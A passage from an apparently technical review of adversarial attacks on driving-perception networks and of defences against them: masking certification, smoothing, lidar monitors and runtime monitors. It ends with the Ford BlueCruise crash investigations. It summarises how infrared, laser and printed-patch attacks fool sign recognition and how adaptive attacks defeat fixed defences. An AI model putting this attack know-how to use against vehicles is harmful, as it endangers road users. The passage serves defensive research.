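A tighter crop might help. According to Tang and colleagues, Apollo uses one network to locate a light and another to judge its colour. If the second network receives only the part of the image inside the light's box, a patch below the box can't affect it directly, but the patch could still cause the first network to draw the wrong box. Pavlitska and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It would not stop the laser stripe attack, because the stripe covers the light itself.

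### Fixed transformations as a defence

Some defences try to erase an attacker's pattern by changing every image in the same way before the network receives it. Like pre-filters, they are hand-written and fixed, but they reject nothing.

One filter reduces colour depth, for example by rounding each channel, on a scale of 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 32. A change from 100 to 105 disappears because both values become 96, but a change from 47 to 49 grows because the values become 32 and 64. Rounding can remove small random changes, but an attacker who knows the rounding thresholds can choose small changes that cross them. Physical attacks with light or print usually cause much larger changes, which survive the rounding.

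Smoothing has a similar weakness. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. A three-by-three filter removes a single odd pixel but keeps any pattern that fills at least five of the nine pixels in its window. Attackers can therefore use coarser patterns, which are also easier to project or print.

Zimmer and colleagues tested two kinds of smoothing against their infrared patterns, using digital images under the lighting that suited the attack best.

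| | Attack success | Errors on normal signs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.16% | 1.24% |
| Smoothing over near neighbours | 61.77% | 3.44% |
| Smoothing over a wider area | 67.72% | 4.65% |
| Training on attacked images | 62.89% | 1.33% |

Smoothing stopped about a third of the attacks but raised the error rate on untampered signs from 12 to about 34 per 1,000. Training the network on attacked images gave almost the same protection with hardly any loss of accuracy in normal use. On these figures, the learned defence is clearly the better choice, though neither would make the system safe.

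An attacker who knows about a fixed transformation can run a copy of it and search for patterns that still work after it is applied. Zimmer and colleagues' method needs only a network's output scores, so the same search could run with smoothing switched on. A search that takes a defence into account should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so a defence that looks good against old attack patterns may look much worse against new ones. Sato and colleagues left out defences without a mathematical guarantee, on the grounds that adaptive attacks generally defeat them. They tested a masking method that has such a guarantee, and it failed against infrared light too.

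A fixed rule is easy to review because an engineer can work out exactly what it will do, but an attacker who has learned the rule can do the same. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising the row order, which makes the camera's behaviour unpredictable from one frame to the next.

Fixed rules can also detect signs of an attack instead of trying to erase it. Kühr and colleagues wrote one that checks whether very bright red and blue pixels outnumber very bright green ones around overexposed areas, which is the trace that infrared light leaves in their camera's images. It raised two false alarms on about 27,000 normal images and caught between 55 and 99 per cent of attacked images, depending on the test. The rule is specific to that sensor, so a maker would have to derive a new one for another camera.

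### Cars on the market

Most of these experiments used research software, open-source networks or cameras bought separately. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried attacks first published between 2018 and 2022 on four car models from 2023 and 2024. These attacks use printed patterns to stop a network from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers designed each pattern on a publicly available network, hoping it would also work on the car's unknown network.

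Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack pattern, with three runs each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car model. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests of transferring the patterns between research networks.

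Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to what happens in a complete car. But the tests used only three runs per combination, and an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent. The tests also took place in sunny weather at 5 mph. For one car model, the results are worse than the average suggests, since two patterns designed without access to that car hid a stop sign in every run.

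Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still acted as though the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to prevent recognition throughout the approach.

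If a car remembers every sign it detects, an attack that hides a real sign must succeed at every opportunity. With n independent opportunities and a probability p of success at each, the chance of this is pⁿ. An attack that makes the car report a false sign needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, these probabilities are 3 per cent and 97 per cent. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent succeeded at most 6.6 per cent of the time.

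The formula assumes independence. That assumption is as doubtful for a printed pattern, which stays on the sign for the whole approach, as it was for low sun. The road tests also only partly fit the explanation. The model that missed stop signs was one of the three with memory, and the model without memory recognised the stop sign in every attack. Differences between the networks probably matter too.

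Memory makes a real sign harder to hide, but it also makes a car hold on to a false sign after a single detection. Region filters help against false signs. A map filter could block that detection if the map shows no sign at that location, but it couldn't block a false reading of a real sign in its proper place. Wang and colleagues' results can't show how much filters contributed, because the software in the four cars is closed and the makers do not disclose whether it contains any.

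The newer infrared studies did not test complete production systems. Zimmer and colleagues used open-source models and reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others, while Kühr and colleagues limited their tests to recognition networks. In a car that remembers earlier frames, similarly high success rates per frame could lead to very different results. If each of 20 frames were an independent chance to recognise the sign, an attack that succeeds in 98 per cent of frames would hide it throughout the approach 67 per cent of the time. An attack that succeeds in 80 per cent of frames would do so about 1 per cent of the time. An attack that makes the car misread the sign is harder to assess, because the car might remember the wrong reading.

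## Fixed rules that mask repeatedly or check alongside the detector

When a pre-filter rejects a stop sign, no later step can recover it. Some designs use fixed rules without this risk. The software can hide one part of the image at a time and run the network on every version, so each part stays visible in at least one version. A hand-written rule can also run beside the network and add objects, raise an alarm or trigger more cautious behavior.

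### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

An adversarial patch is a pattern, often a printed sticker, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Software could cover the patch if its location were known. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works without the location. It protects image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label.

The software places an opaque square, called a mask, over the image at a fixed series of positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one mask covers any patch up to a chosen size. For example, on a strip of six pixels numbered 0 to 5, masks over pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5 cover every possible patch two pixels wide. In general, masks of width m placed s pixels apart cover every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. The same rule applies separately to the height and width of an image. For an image 224 pixels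 square and a patch 32 pixels square, which is about 2 per cent of the area, using six positions in each direction (36 masks in total) requires masks 64 pixels square.

In the first round, the network labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If the image is an untampered photograph of a dog, the network usually labels every copy "dog", and the software outputs that label. If there is a patch, at least one mask hides it completely, and the network should still label that copy "dog". But the patch may make the network label most of the other copies "cat", in which case a majority vote would choose the wrong label.

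In the second round, the software resolves the disagreement by adding each mask in turn to every copy whose label differs from the majority. If the first mask hid the patch, none of the new copies contains it, so they should all give "dog", and the software accepts that label. If the patch was still visible in a copy that gave "fox", one of the second masks covers it, and that new copy should give "dog". The new copies then disagree, so the software discards "fox". If no minority label survives, the software outputs the majority label.

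### What the proof requires

The proof has two conditions. The masks must cover every patch the attacker could use, and the network must label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If both hold, a wrong label can't reach the output:

- The first-round copies can't all agree on a wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch.
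- A wrong majority label can't win by default. The correct label would then be in the minority, and the copy that hides the patch would already have passed the second round.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that a label is correct, since a network can give every masked copy of an image the same wrong label. To certify an image, a tester needs its true label and has to check every pair of masks, which for 36 masks means 666 combinations. A car on the road has no true labels to check against, so the certificate applies only to test images. The share of test images that pass estimates how often the guarantee would hold in use.

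The first condition resembles containment, because a reviewer can check the geometry by hand. The second is closer to recall, and a tester has to measure it for each network.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1 per cent of test images against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. No patch of that size, wherever the attacker put it, could make the defended network mislabel those images. The best earlier defence certified 26.0 per cent. Xiang and colleagues' defence lowered the network's accuracy on untampered images from 84.8 to 83.9 per cent.

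The main drawback was speed. Each image took about 0.67 seconds with 36 masks, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 9 metres in that time. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but also lowered the certified share to 44.3 per cent. Faster hardware or running the copies in parallel would help.

The guarantee covers one small, localised change whose maximum size the designer knows. When Xiang and colleagues allowed a patch half as wide and half as tall as the image, they could certify only 20.5 per cent of images. In a sample of 500 images, the certified share fell from 63.2 per cent with one patch covering 2 per cent of the image to 45.8 per cent with two patches covering 1 per cent each. Fog and low sun change nearly every pixel, so the guarantee does not cover them.

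### Object detection and later versions

A car needs to find objects as well as label images. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) adapts masking to object detectors. It draws a vertical or horizontal line across the image, masks everything on one side, and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this with other lines. If a printed patch is to the left of a pedestrian, masking everything to the left of a line between them hides the patch and keeps the pedestrian visible. If the patch is on the pedestrian's coat, the detector has to recognise the person from whatever part remains visible. Because each mask hides a whole side of the image, the designer doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape.

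Finally, the software merges the boxes from all the copies and removes duplicates. This is a form of OR, because a box from any copy can reach the output. If a copy doesn't contain the patch, the patch can't suppress a detection made on that copy, unless removing duplicates deletes the detection. *ObjectSeeker* includes a pruning step designed to prevent such deletions.

The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, not patches that create phantom ones, and it applies only to objects the detector can still find on the masked copies. Running a detector on many partial images may also produce extra false alarms. For a car, it is often right to prioritize preventing missed objects over preventing false alarms.

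*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several kinds of object in one image. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, so that it grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of the number of pairs of masks. It still requires a known patch size and leaves unknown sizes to future work.

Some defences offer a weaker guarantee, which is only that a harmful patch will raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to images that the network misclassifies or whose masked copies receive different labels. For certified images, the method detects every harmful patched version but does not recover the right label. Xiang and colleagues had found that an earlier alarm-only defence could certify up to 74.3 per cent of ImageNet images, more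 than their own defence could. But an attacker could make an alarm-only system raise the alarm constantly and never give an answer, which is a serious problem in a driverless car.

*MRCert* (2026) addresses the missing true labels and presents the first masking defence that can certify recovery for patched images after deployment.

### When the masks hide the sign

Most photographs of dogs still look like dogs with a sixth of the image covered, but road signs are harder to recognise when partly covered. Sato and colleagues, whose infrared attack made networks misread signs, also tested whether PatchCleanser would stop it. They simulated the attack on networks that classify cropped signs, using masks designed for patches covering either 2 or 4 per cent of the image. The table averages the results over four combinations of network and sign.

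| | Normal signs | Attacked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the defence | 95% | 29% |
| Correct with 2% masks | 82% | 4% |
| Correct with 4% masks | 66% | 4% |
| Wrongly certified with 2% masks | 13% | 54% |
| Wrongly certified with 4% masks | 29% | 71% |

The defence made the results worse in every column. Averaged over normal and attacked signs, it wrongly certified 33.5 per cent of cases with the smaller masks and 50 per cent with the larger ones. In one example, all 36 masked copies of a stop sign were classified as "yield". The masks had covered the lettering, and Sato and colleagues note that a person might not have recognised some of these images either.

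These results are consistent with the proof, because the signs did not meet its second condition. The network mislabelled clean signs once two masks covered them. Xiang and colleagues' certification procedure compares each answer with the true label, so it would not have certified any of these images. The "wrongly certified" figures count cases where the masked copies agreed on a wrong label. A car has no true label to check against, so it could accept such wrong labels if it treated agreement as proof.

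With the smaller masks, the first condition also failed. The infrared spots were about 10 pixels wide, but the masks were designed for patches up to 9 pixels wide. On an image 60 pixels wide, the covering rule gives masks that are 17 pixels wide and start 9 pixels apart. Neither of the first two masks fully covers a spot over pixels 8 to 17, because the first ends at pixel 16 and the second starts at pixel 9. The larger masks closed this gap but hid more of the sign, and wrong agreement became more common. An attacker can also enlarge the spot without drivers noticing.

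Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, confirmed on a standard collection of German signs that a single mask could hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. As a result, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of images with normally trained networks. When they trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, most often over the centre, the certified share for one network rose from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent. Accuracy against real patches designed for each image rose from 74.6 to 85.7 per cent.

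This large improvement came entirely from the learned part, since the masks and the certification procedure stayed the same. Two in five signs still have no guarantee, and the guarantee still does not cover an infrared spot too large for one mask.

Sato and colleagues proposed a different fixed rule that looks for speckle, the fine grain of bright and dark dots that forms when laser light reflects from a rough surface. The rule selects pixels in the false colours that infrared produces in that camera, then checks how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. If more than 1 per cent of the region changes sharply, the rule flags an attack.

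On 75 attacked and 75 normal daytime images, the rule caught 96 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of normal signs. At night, it caught 92 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of normal signs. A car that checked one image per sign would raise a false alarm at about one normal sign in 15 at night. The samples are small, but the design is attractive because the rule removes nothing from the network's input.

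### A height rule beside a lidar network

The clearest example of a rule that runs alongside the detector is a lidar monitor from Intel, described in *Safe Perception* (2022). Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues built it to find objects missed by their main detector, PointPillars, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in lidar data.

The monitor starts with a hand-written height rule. It arranges the laser points as an image, with the lowest beam in the bottom row, and works upwards. It treats points as road as long as the slope between neighbouring points is no more than 5 degrees, a rise of about 9 centimetres per metre. A steeper slope marks the start of an obstacle. Points well above the road but low enough for the car to hit get an obstacle score of 1. Points on the road, or high enough for the car to pass underneath, get 0. Ambiguous points get a score in between that depends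 on the slope.

Two neural networks help with the ambiguous points. One estimates from the lidar data which patches of ground contain an object, and the other labels each pixel of the camera image with a class such as car, road or sky. The monitor keeps every point with a height score above 0.9, whatever the networks output. It keeps points that score between 0.5 and 0.9 only if the networks' outputs support them strongly enough, and discards the rest. Buerkle and colleagues use this rule to prevent the learned components from weakening the safety argument, since the networks can't remove a clear obstacle.

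The networks also can't add a point that scores 0.5 or less, so the height rule still acts as a pre-filter at its lower threshold and caps recall. An object that barely rises above the road, such as a plank lying flat, could fall below that threshold.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the system on 3,046 objects from a public driving dataset. PointPillars gives each box a confidence score, and the results depend heavily on the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection.

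| Minimum confidence | PointPillars alone: misses | PointPillars alone: false alarms | With monitor: misses | With monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

With the network's threshold at 0.5, the monitor recovered 86 of the 90 missed objects and added 53 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have recovered 72 objects and added 215 false alarms, so the monitor was a much better way to reduce misses. Some of the objects it recovered were prominent, including a clearly visible cyclist that PointPillars missed at 0.3 and, in another scene, a truck directly ahead that disappeared from the network's output when the threshold was raised by 0.1. The four objects the monitor missed were all largely hidden behind other vehicles it had found.

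The height rule and the networks both contributed to this result. The table shows the monitor without PointPillars:

| Monitor setting | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Height score above 0.5 | 4 | 539 |
| Height score above 0.9 | 15 | 41 |
| Above 0.9, plus the lidar network | 9 | 41 |
| Above 0.9, plus both networks | 4 | 59 |

The strict height rule alone found 99.5 per cent of the objects without any training. Relaxing it would have recovered 11 more but added 498 false alarms, whereas the two networks also recovered 11 and added 18.

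These figures come from a favourable test. It covered only road areas up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 36 metres in 1.3 seconds. Any overlap with the real object counted as a detection, even if the box was badly placed. The test frames also came from the same drives as the training frames, which probably inflated the networks' results but not the height rule's.

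The monitor's false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind a car on a wet road, and bushes that an inaccurate map placed on the carriageway. The results give false alarms per test set instead of per kilometre, so they don't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

### More caution near the car

A region rule can still use what lies outside the region. Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, uses a fixed region close to the car to decide how strictly the software treats each detection. The engineer chooses this critical area based on factors such as the car's braking ability. The network detects objects inside and outside the area, but inside it the design prioritizes avoiding misses above all else.

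The design modifies a lidar network called PIXOR to have two final stages, one for each area. Both use the same earlier layers, which the engineer leaves unchanged. Ordinary training penalises every deviation from the correct box, but the engineer retrains the final stage for the critical area with a different measure of error. This measure is zero as long as the network detects the vehicle and places the box within a fixed tolerance, even when small disturbances affect the network's internal values. If the measure reaches zero on the training data, this performance is mathematically guaranteed for those examples, but not for new ones.

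The last step is a hand-written rule for overlapping boxes. A detector often produces several boxes for one car, and the usual software keeps the most probable and deletes the others. In the critical area, Cheng instead draws a box large enough to contain them all. If two boxes are each 4 metres long and one is half a metre further forward, the combined box is 4.5 metres long. This reduces the risk that part of the real car sticks out of its box, where the planner might steer into it, but the larger box can also make a passable gap look too narrow. The rule can't recover an object that the network has missed completely, because if every box falls below the confidence threshold, there is nothing to combine.

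A wrongly drawn region does less harm in Cheng's design than in a filter that discards whatever falls outside it. A car just outside Cheng's critical area only gets the ordinary treatment, whereas Apollo's lidar path drops a pedestrian just outside the mapped road from its output.

Cheng treats false alarms as a performance problem rather than a safety problem, but only in highly automated cars. On this view, a false alarm can be more dangerous than a miss in driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, because the driver remains in control and can compensate for a miss, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

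### Monitors that reject whole images

A runtime monitor can also judge whether the network's answer is trustworthy. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three such monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The first is a fixed rule that accepts an image only if the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of roll. The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejects extreme values. An engineer can read its limits, but they come from the training data. The third is fully learned and compares values inside the network with those the network produced for correct detections during training.

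An image has to pass all three, as with chained pre-filters. But here a rejection signals to the rest of the system that it has no reliable answer, whereas an empty result from a pre-filter looks the same as a clear road.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images and counted an image as an error if any box was missed, false or poorly placed. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
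|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so. They left errors in 10.5 per cent of images, not much less than the 12.0 per cent that would have remained if the same number had been rejected at random. The fixed position rule detected errors hardly better than chance, though its main purpose is to keep the aircraft within its stated operating conditions, and it does that reliably if the position data are right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

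They also tested the second and third monitors on deliberately degraded images. At the highest brightness setting, the network made errors on 60.5 per cent of images. The image-property monitor caught them all, but only by rejecting every image, including the 39.5 per cent that the network had handled correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network made errors on 38.6 per cent of images, and the same monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of these. Simple limits on brightness and similar properties can evidently recognise a badly overexposed image, but can't be relied on for every kind of degradation.

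Another monitor is designed to keep its learned rules readable. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a program to group driving images by weather, place, time of day and image quality, and to predict whether a detector would miss an object. The program learned ten rules, each with a typical image that a person can inspect. Two of the rules marked unreliable conditions: clear nights on city streets with poor visibility, and overcast days on city streets. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can match one to a greater or lesser degree.

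According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, with little loss of availability. The results support only the claim about availability. The detector missed something in about 41 per cent of test images. The monitor caught these misses in 1.75 per cent of all test images and wrongly rejected another 1.4 per cent. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught misses in 20 per cent of images but wrongly rejected 24 per cent. About 55 per cent of the fuzzy monitor's alarms were justified, which is somewhat better than chance, but there were too few alarms to make much difference to safety.

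Salvi and colleagues also did a separate count of the misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead. These made up about 0.5 per cent of images, or roughly 11 cases, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them. A neural-network monitor caught most, but wrongly rejected 77 per cent of images. There were too few cases to rank the monitors reliably, but none gave useful protection with an acceptable number of false alarms. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable.

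The readable rules may therefore be more useful before driving begins. Salvi and colleagues used them to write a list of permitted operating conditions that a person can check. But the rules came from data, so they can be wrong wherever the data were unrepresentative.

### Acting on the worst plausible reading

Software can respond cautiously to an uncertain reading instead of rejecting it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* with a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Two networks estimate the gap to that vehicle and the car's position and heading in the lane.

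Another network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values, turns each estimate into a set of possible true situations. A hand-written risk function then picks the most dangerous one, and the car acts as if it were real. For example, if the estimated gap is 30 metres and the learned set runs from 22 to 34 metres, the car acts as if the gap were 22 metres. This isn't cautious enough if the true gap is 18 metres.

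The safety proof assumes that the car is safe with perfect perception, that the true situation is always in the learned set, and that any action that is safe in a more dangerous situation is also safe in a less dangerous one. The last assumption fits braking better than steering. Braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also enough for one 30 metres ahead, but steering that brings a car back from the right edge of the lane could push a car near the left edge out of the lane.

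Miao and colleagues ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 fog and rain scenarios. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73 per cent) and left the nine clear-weather scenarios safe.

With the added caution, journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception. The car responds to a false or exaggerated danger by driving somewhat more carefully, whereas the landing monitors reject the whole image.

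In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true situation was sometimes outside the learned set, so the second condition failed. On new data, the set contained the true situation 91.2 per cent of the time. The outcome also depended strongly on the steering method. With the same learned network and risk function, the correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one method, 12 with another and 6 with the third.

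## Cars that ignore stationary objects at high speed

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed a driver has set and slows the car behind slower traffic. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), an investigation summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that in some Ford cars, the system does not respond at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more to objects that the sensors report as stationary, including stopped vehicles. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can falsely detect stationary objects at long distances.

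The rule acts after detection, so it suppresses a response instead of filtering the detector's input. The software can still keep a stopped car on its list of objects for emergency braking to use. But for cruise control, the result is the same as if a pre-filter had removed the car. At 70 mph, the rule prevents cruise control from ever braking for a phantom stationary obstacle or a real stopped vehicle.

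### How the rule works

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the rule in more detail. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't make regulations. The report gives the threshold as 65 mph instead of 62, which doesn't affect the crashes below. It also explains that an object counts as stationary only if the sensors have never classified it as moving. Cruise control therefore doesn't respond to a lorry that had already stopped when the sensors first detected it, but the rule doesn't apply to a lorry that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it.

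The distinction makes sense for radar, which measures how quickly the distance to an object is shrinking. From a car travelling at 70 mph, that speed is 70 mph for a stopped car, a road sign or a bridge, but only 20 mph for a lorry ahead moving at 50 mph. Radar can therefore easily tell slower traffic from the roadside by its speed, but a stopped car is hard to tell apart from a sign or a bridge.

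The problem gets worse with distance. At a firm but ordinary braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 62 mph and about 190 metres from 75 mph. At 190 metres, an object one lane to the side is only about one degree off straight ahead. Ford told the NTSB that its software is more likely to select the wrong target at long range. Ford was also concerned about how sudden, needless braking would affect surrounding traffic.

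The rule applies during much of the car's intended use. Ford's BlueCruise system combines cruise control with automatic steering. Drivers can use it with their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph, and with their hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph. A driver travelling at a 70 mph speed limit is already above the rule's 65 mph threshold. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but according to the NTSB it doesn't specifically mention that the car will not slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph.

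### The two fatal crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation in April 2024 after two fatal crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in January 2025. The investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-E cars from model years 2021 to 2024. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed it, and there is no clear sign of a recall.

Both crashes happened at night and involved a Mach-E traveling at more than 70 mph in hands-free mode. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash.

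On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. The module that should have logged what the Ford's sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, so we don't know when they detected the Honda, or whether they did.

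On 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, the Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In this crash, the module worked and logged the vehicle ahead five times a second. The middle column of the table is calculated from the Ford's recorded speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead, according to the log |
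|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and to the right |
| 1.8 seconds | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 seconds | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 seconds | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead |

The NTSB thinks the moving vehicle was a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the two stopped cars. If so, the sensors were tracking a car slightly beyond the Elantra while the log contained no sign of the Elantra. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until shortly before then, but the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes because the log covers only the last two seconds.

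One second before impact, the Ford's front camera saved a low-resolution image showing the Elantra about 30 metres ahead, with what looks like a person beside it. The camera software registered no threat, so the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar alone.

### Separating the causes

Several things went wrong together in each crash.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
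| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45) |
| Speed rule | In force | In force |
| First record of the stopped vehicle | No data | 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | On, but never requested | On, but never requested |
| Driver | Distracted by the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |

In Philadelphia, the late detection alone was enough to prevent cruise control from helping. In another calculation, the NTSB assumes a 0.2-second delay followed by braking at 1 g, about as hard as such a car can brake on a dry road. On those assumptions, stopping from 71 mph takes about 58 metres, so braking had to begin about 1.8 seconds before impact. Starting 0.4 seconds before impact would have slowed the Ford by only about 5 mph. Removing only the speed rule would almost certainly not have saved anyone.

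Earlier detection alone would not have made cruise control brake, because the rule would still have blocked a response at that speed. Correcting the rule alone would not have made it brake either, because detection came too late. Earlier detection could still have helped by giving emergency braking time to act.

The log doesn't show why the Elantra was missing for so long. The speed rule alone is a poor explanation, because the software logged a stationary vehicle at 0.4 seconds, when the Ford was travelling at nearly 72 mph. This fits both agencies' descriptions, in which the rule blocks the response rather than the detection.

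The rule could have mattered more in the San Antonio case. If the sensors detected the Honda several seconds away on that straight, lit road, the rule would have kept cruise control from slowing the car. If they detected it as late as they detected the Elantra, the rule made almost no difference. The sensor log is missing, so the evidence doesn't favor either possibility.

Emergency braking is a separate system, and the speed rule does not explain why it failed. According to the owner's manual, it can respond to moving and stationary vehicles at any speed above 3 mph. But the software requires a confidence of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, from the combined radar and camera data, and in Philadelphia the confidence for the stationary vehicle stayed at 0 until impact. The NTSB points out that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar reports a stationary vehicle,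 because bridges and similar structures cause false radar detections. Like the speed rule, this caution is meant to avoid unnecessary braking.

The warning system has a lower threshold than emergency braking, but it also reacted too late. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, and nobody knows whether the driver received it. The car's collision systems also have a fixed limit of 50 mph for detecting pedestrians and cyclists, so at 72 mph they would not have responded to the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra.

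The drivers were the last safeguard. In the 30 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the Ford twice alerted its driver for looking away from the road. In the final five seconds he looked mostly at the navigation screen, and his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; the state's limit is 0.08. The car's monitoring camera classed her as attentive because her eyes pointed forwards, but she was probably looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to notice the hazard and start to evade it.

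### What the investigators attribute to the rule

The NTSB describes the speed rule in its factual account but does not mention it in its 20 findings, its two statements of probable cause, or its recommendations.

The NTSB names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. For San Antonio, it also cites the inability of the car's partial automation, including emergency braking, "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead". That wording could include the rule but doesn't single it out. The Honda's position in the middle lane also contributed, and its driver's heavy intoxication may explain why it was there. For Philadelphia, the NTSB lists the driver's speed and Ford's failure to link the automation properly to the car's speed-limit function as contributing factors, but not the sensors' failure to detect the Elantra in time.

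The NTSB also concluded that the car's warning and emergency braking systems likely could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. When Ford built these cars, the main safety-rating programmes tested emergency braking against a stopped car only at much lower speeds, up to 25 mph in the two US programmes and about 50 mph in the European one. At 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone, the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe, and the speed rule would not have applied.

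NHTSA comes closer to blaming the rule. It lists the rule among the limitations its investigation identified, and concludes that limitations in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. But that conclusion groups the rule with poor detection at night, and the agency does not find that the rule caused either crash.

NHTSA's wider review suggests that the problem extends beyond the two fatal nighttime crashes. The agency examined 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving the Mach-E and other Fords with partial automation. Besides the fatal crashes, it found four frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. Many drivers also reported that cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard or the emergency system intervened.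 Some of these events involved slow-moving vehicles, which the rule does not cover, so poor detection must account for part of the pattern.

The crash count is probably too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The data its cars send back don't include whether the airbags went off.

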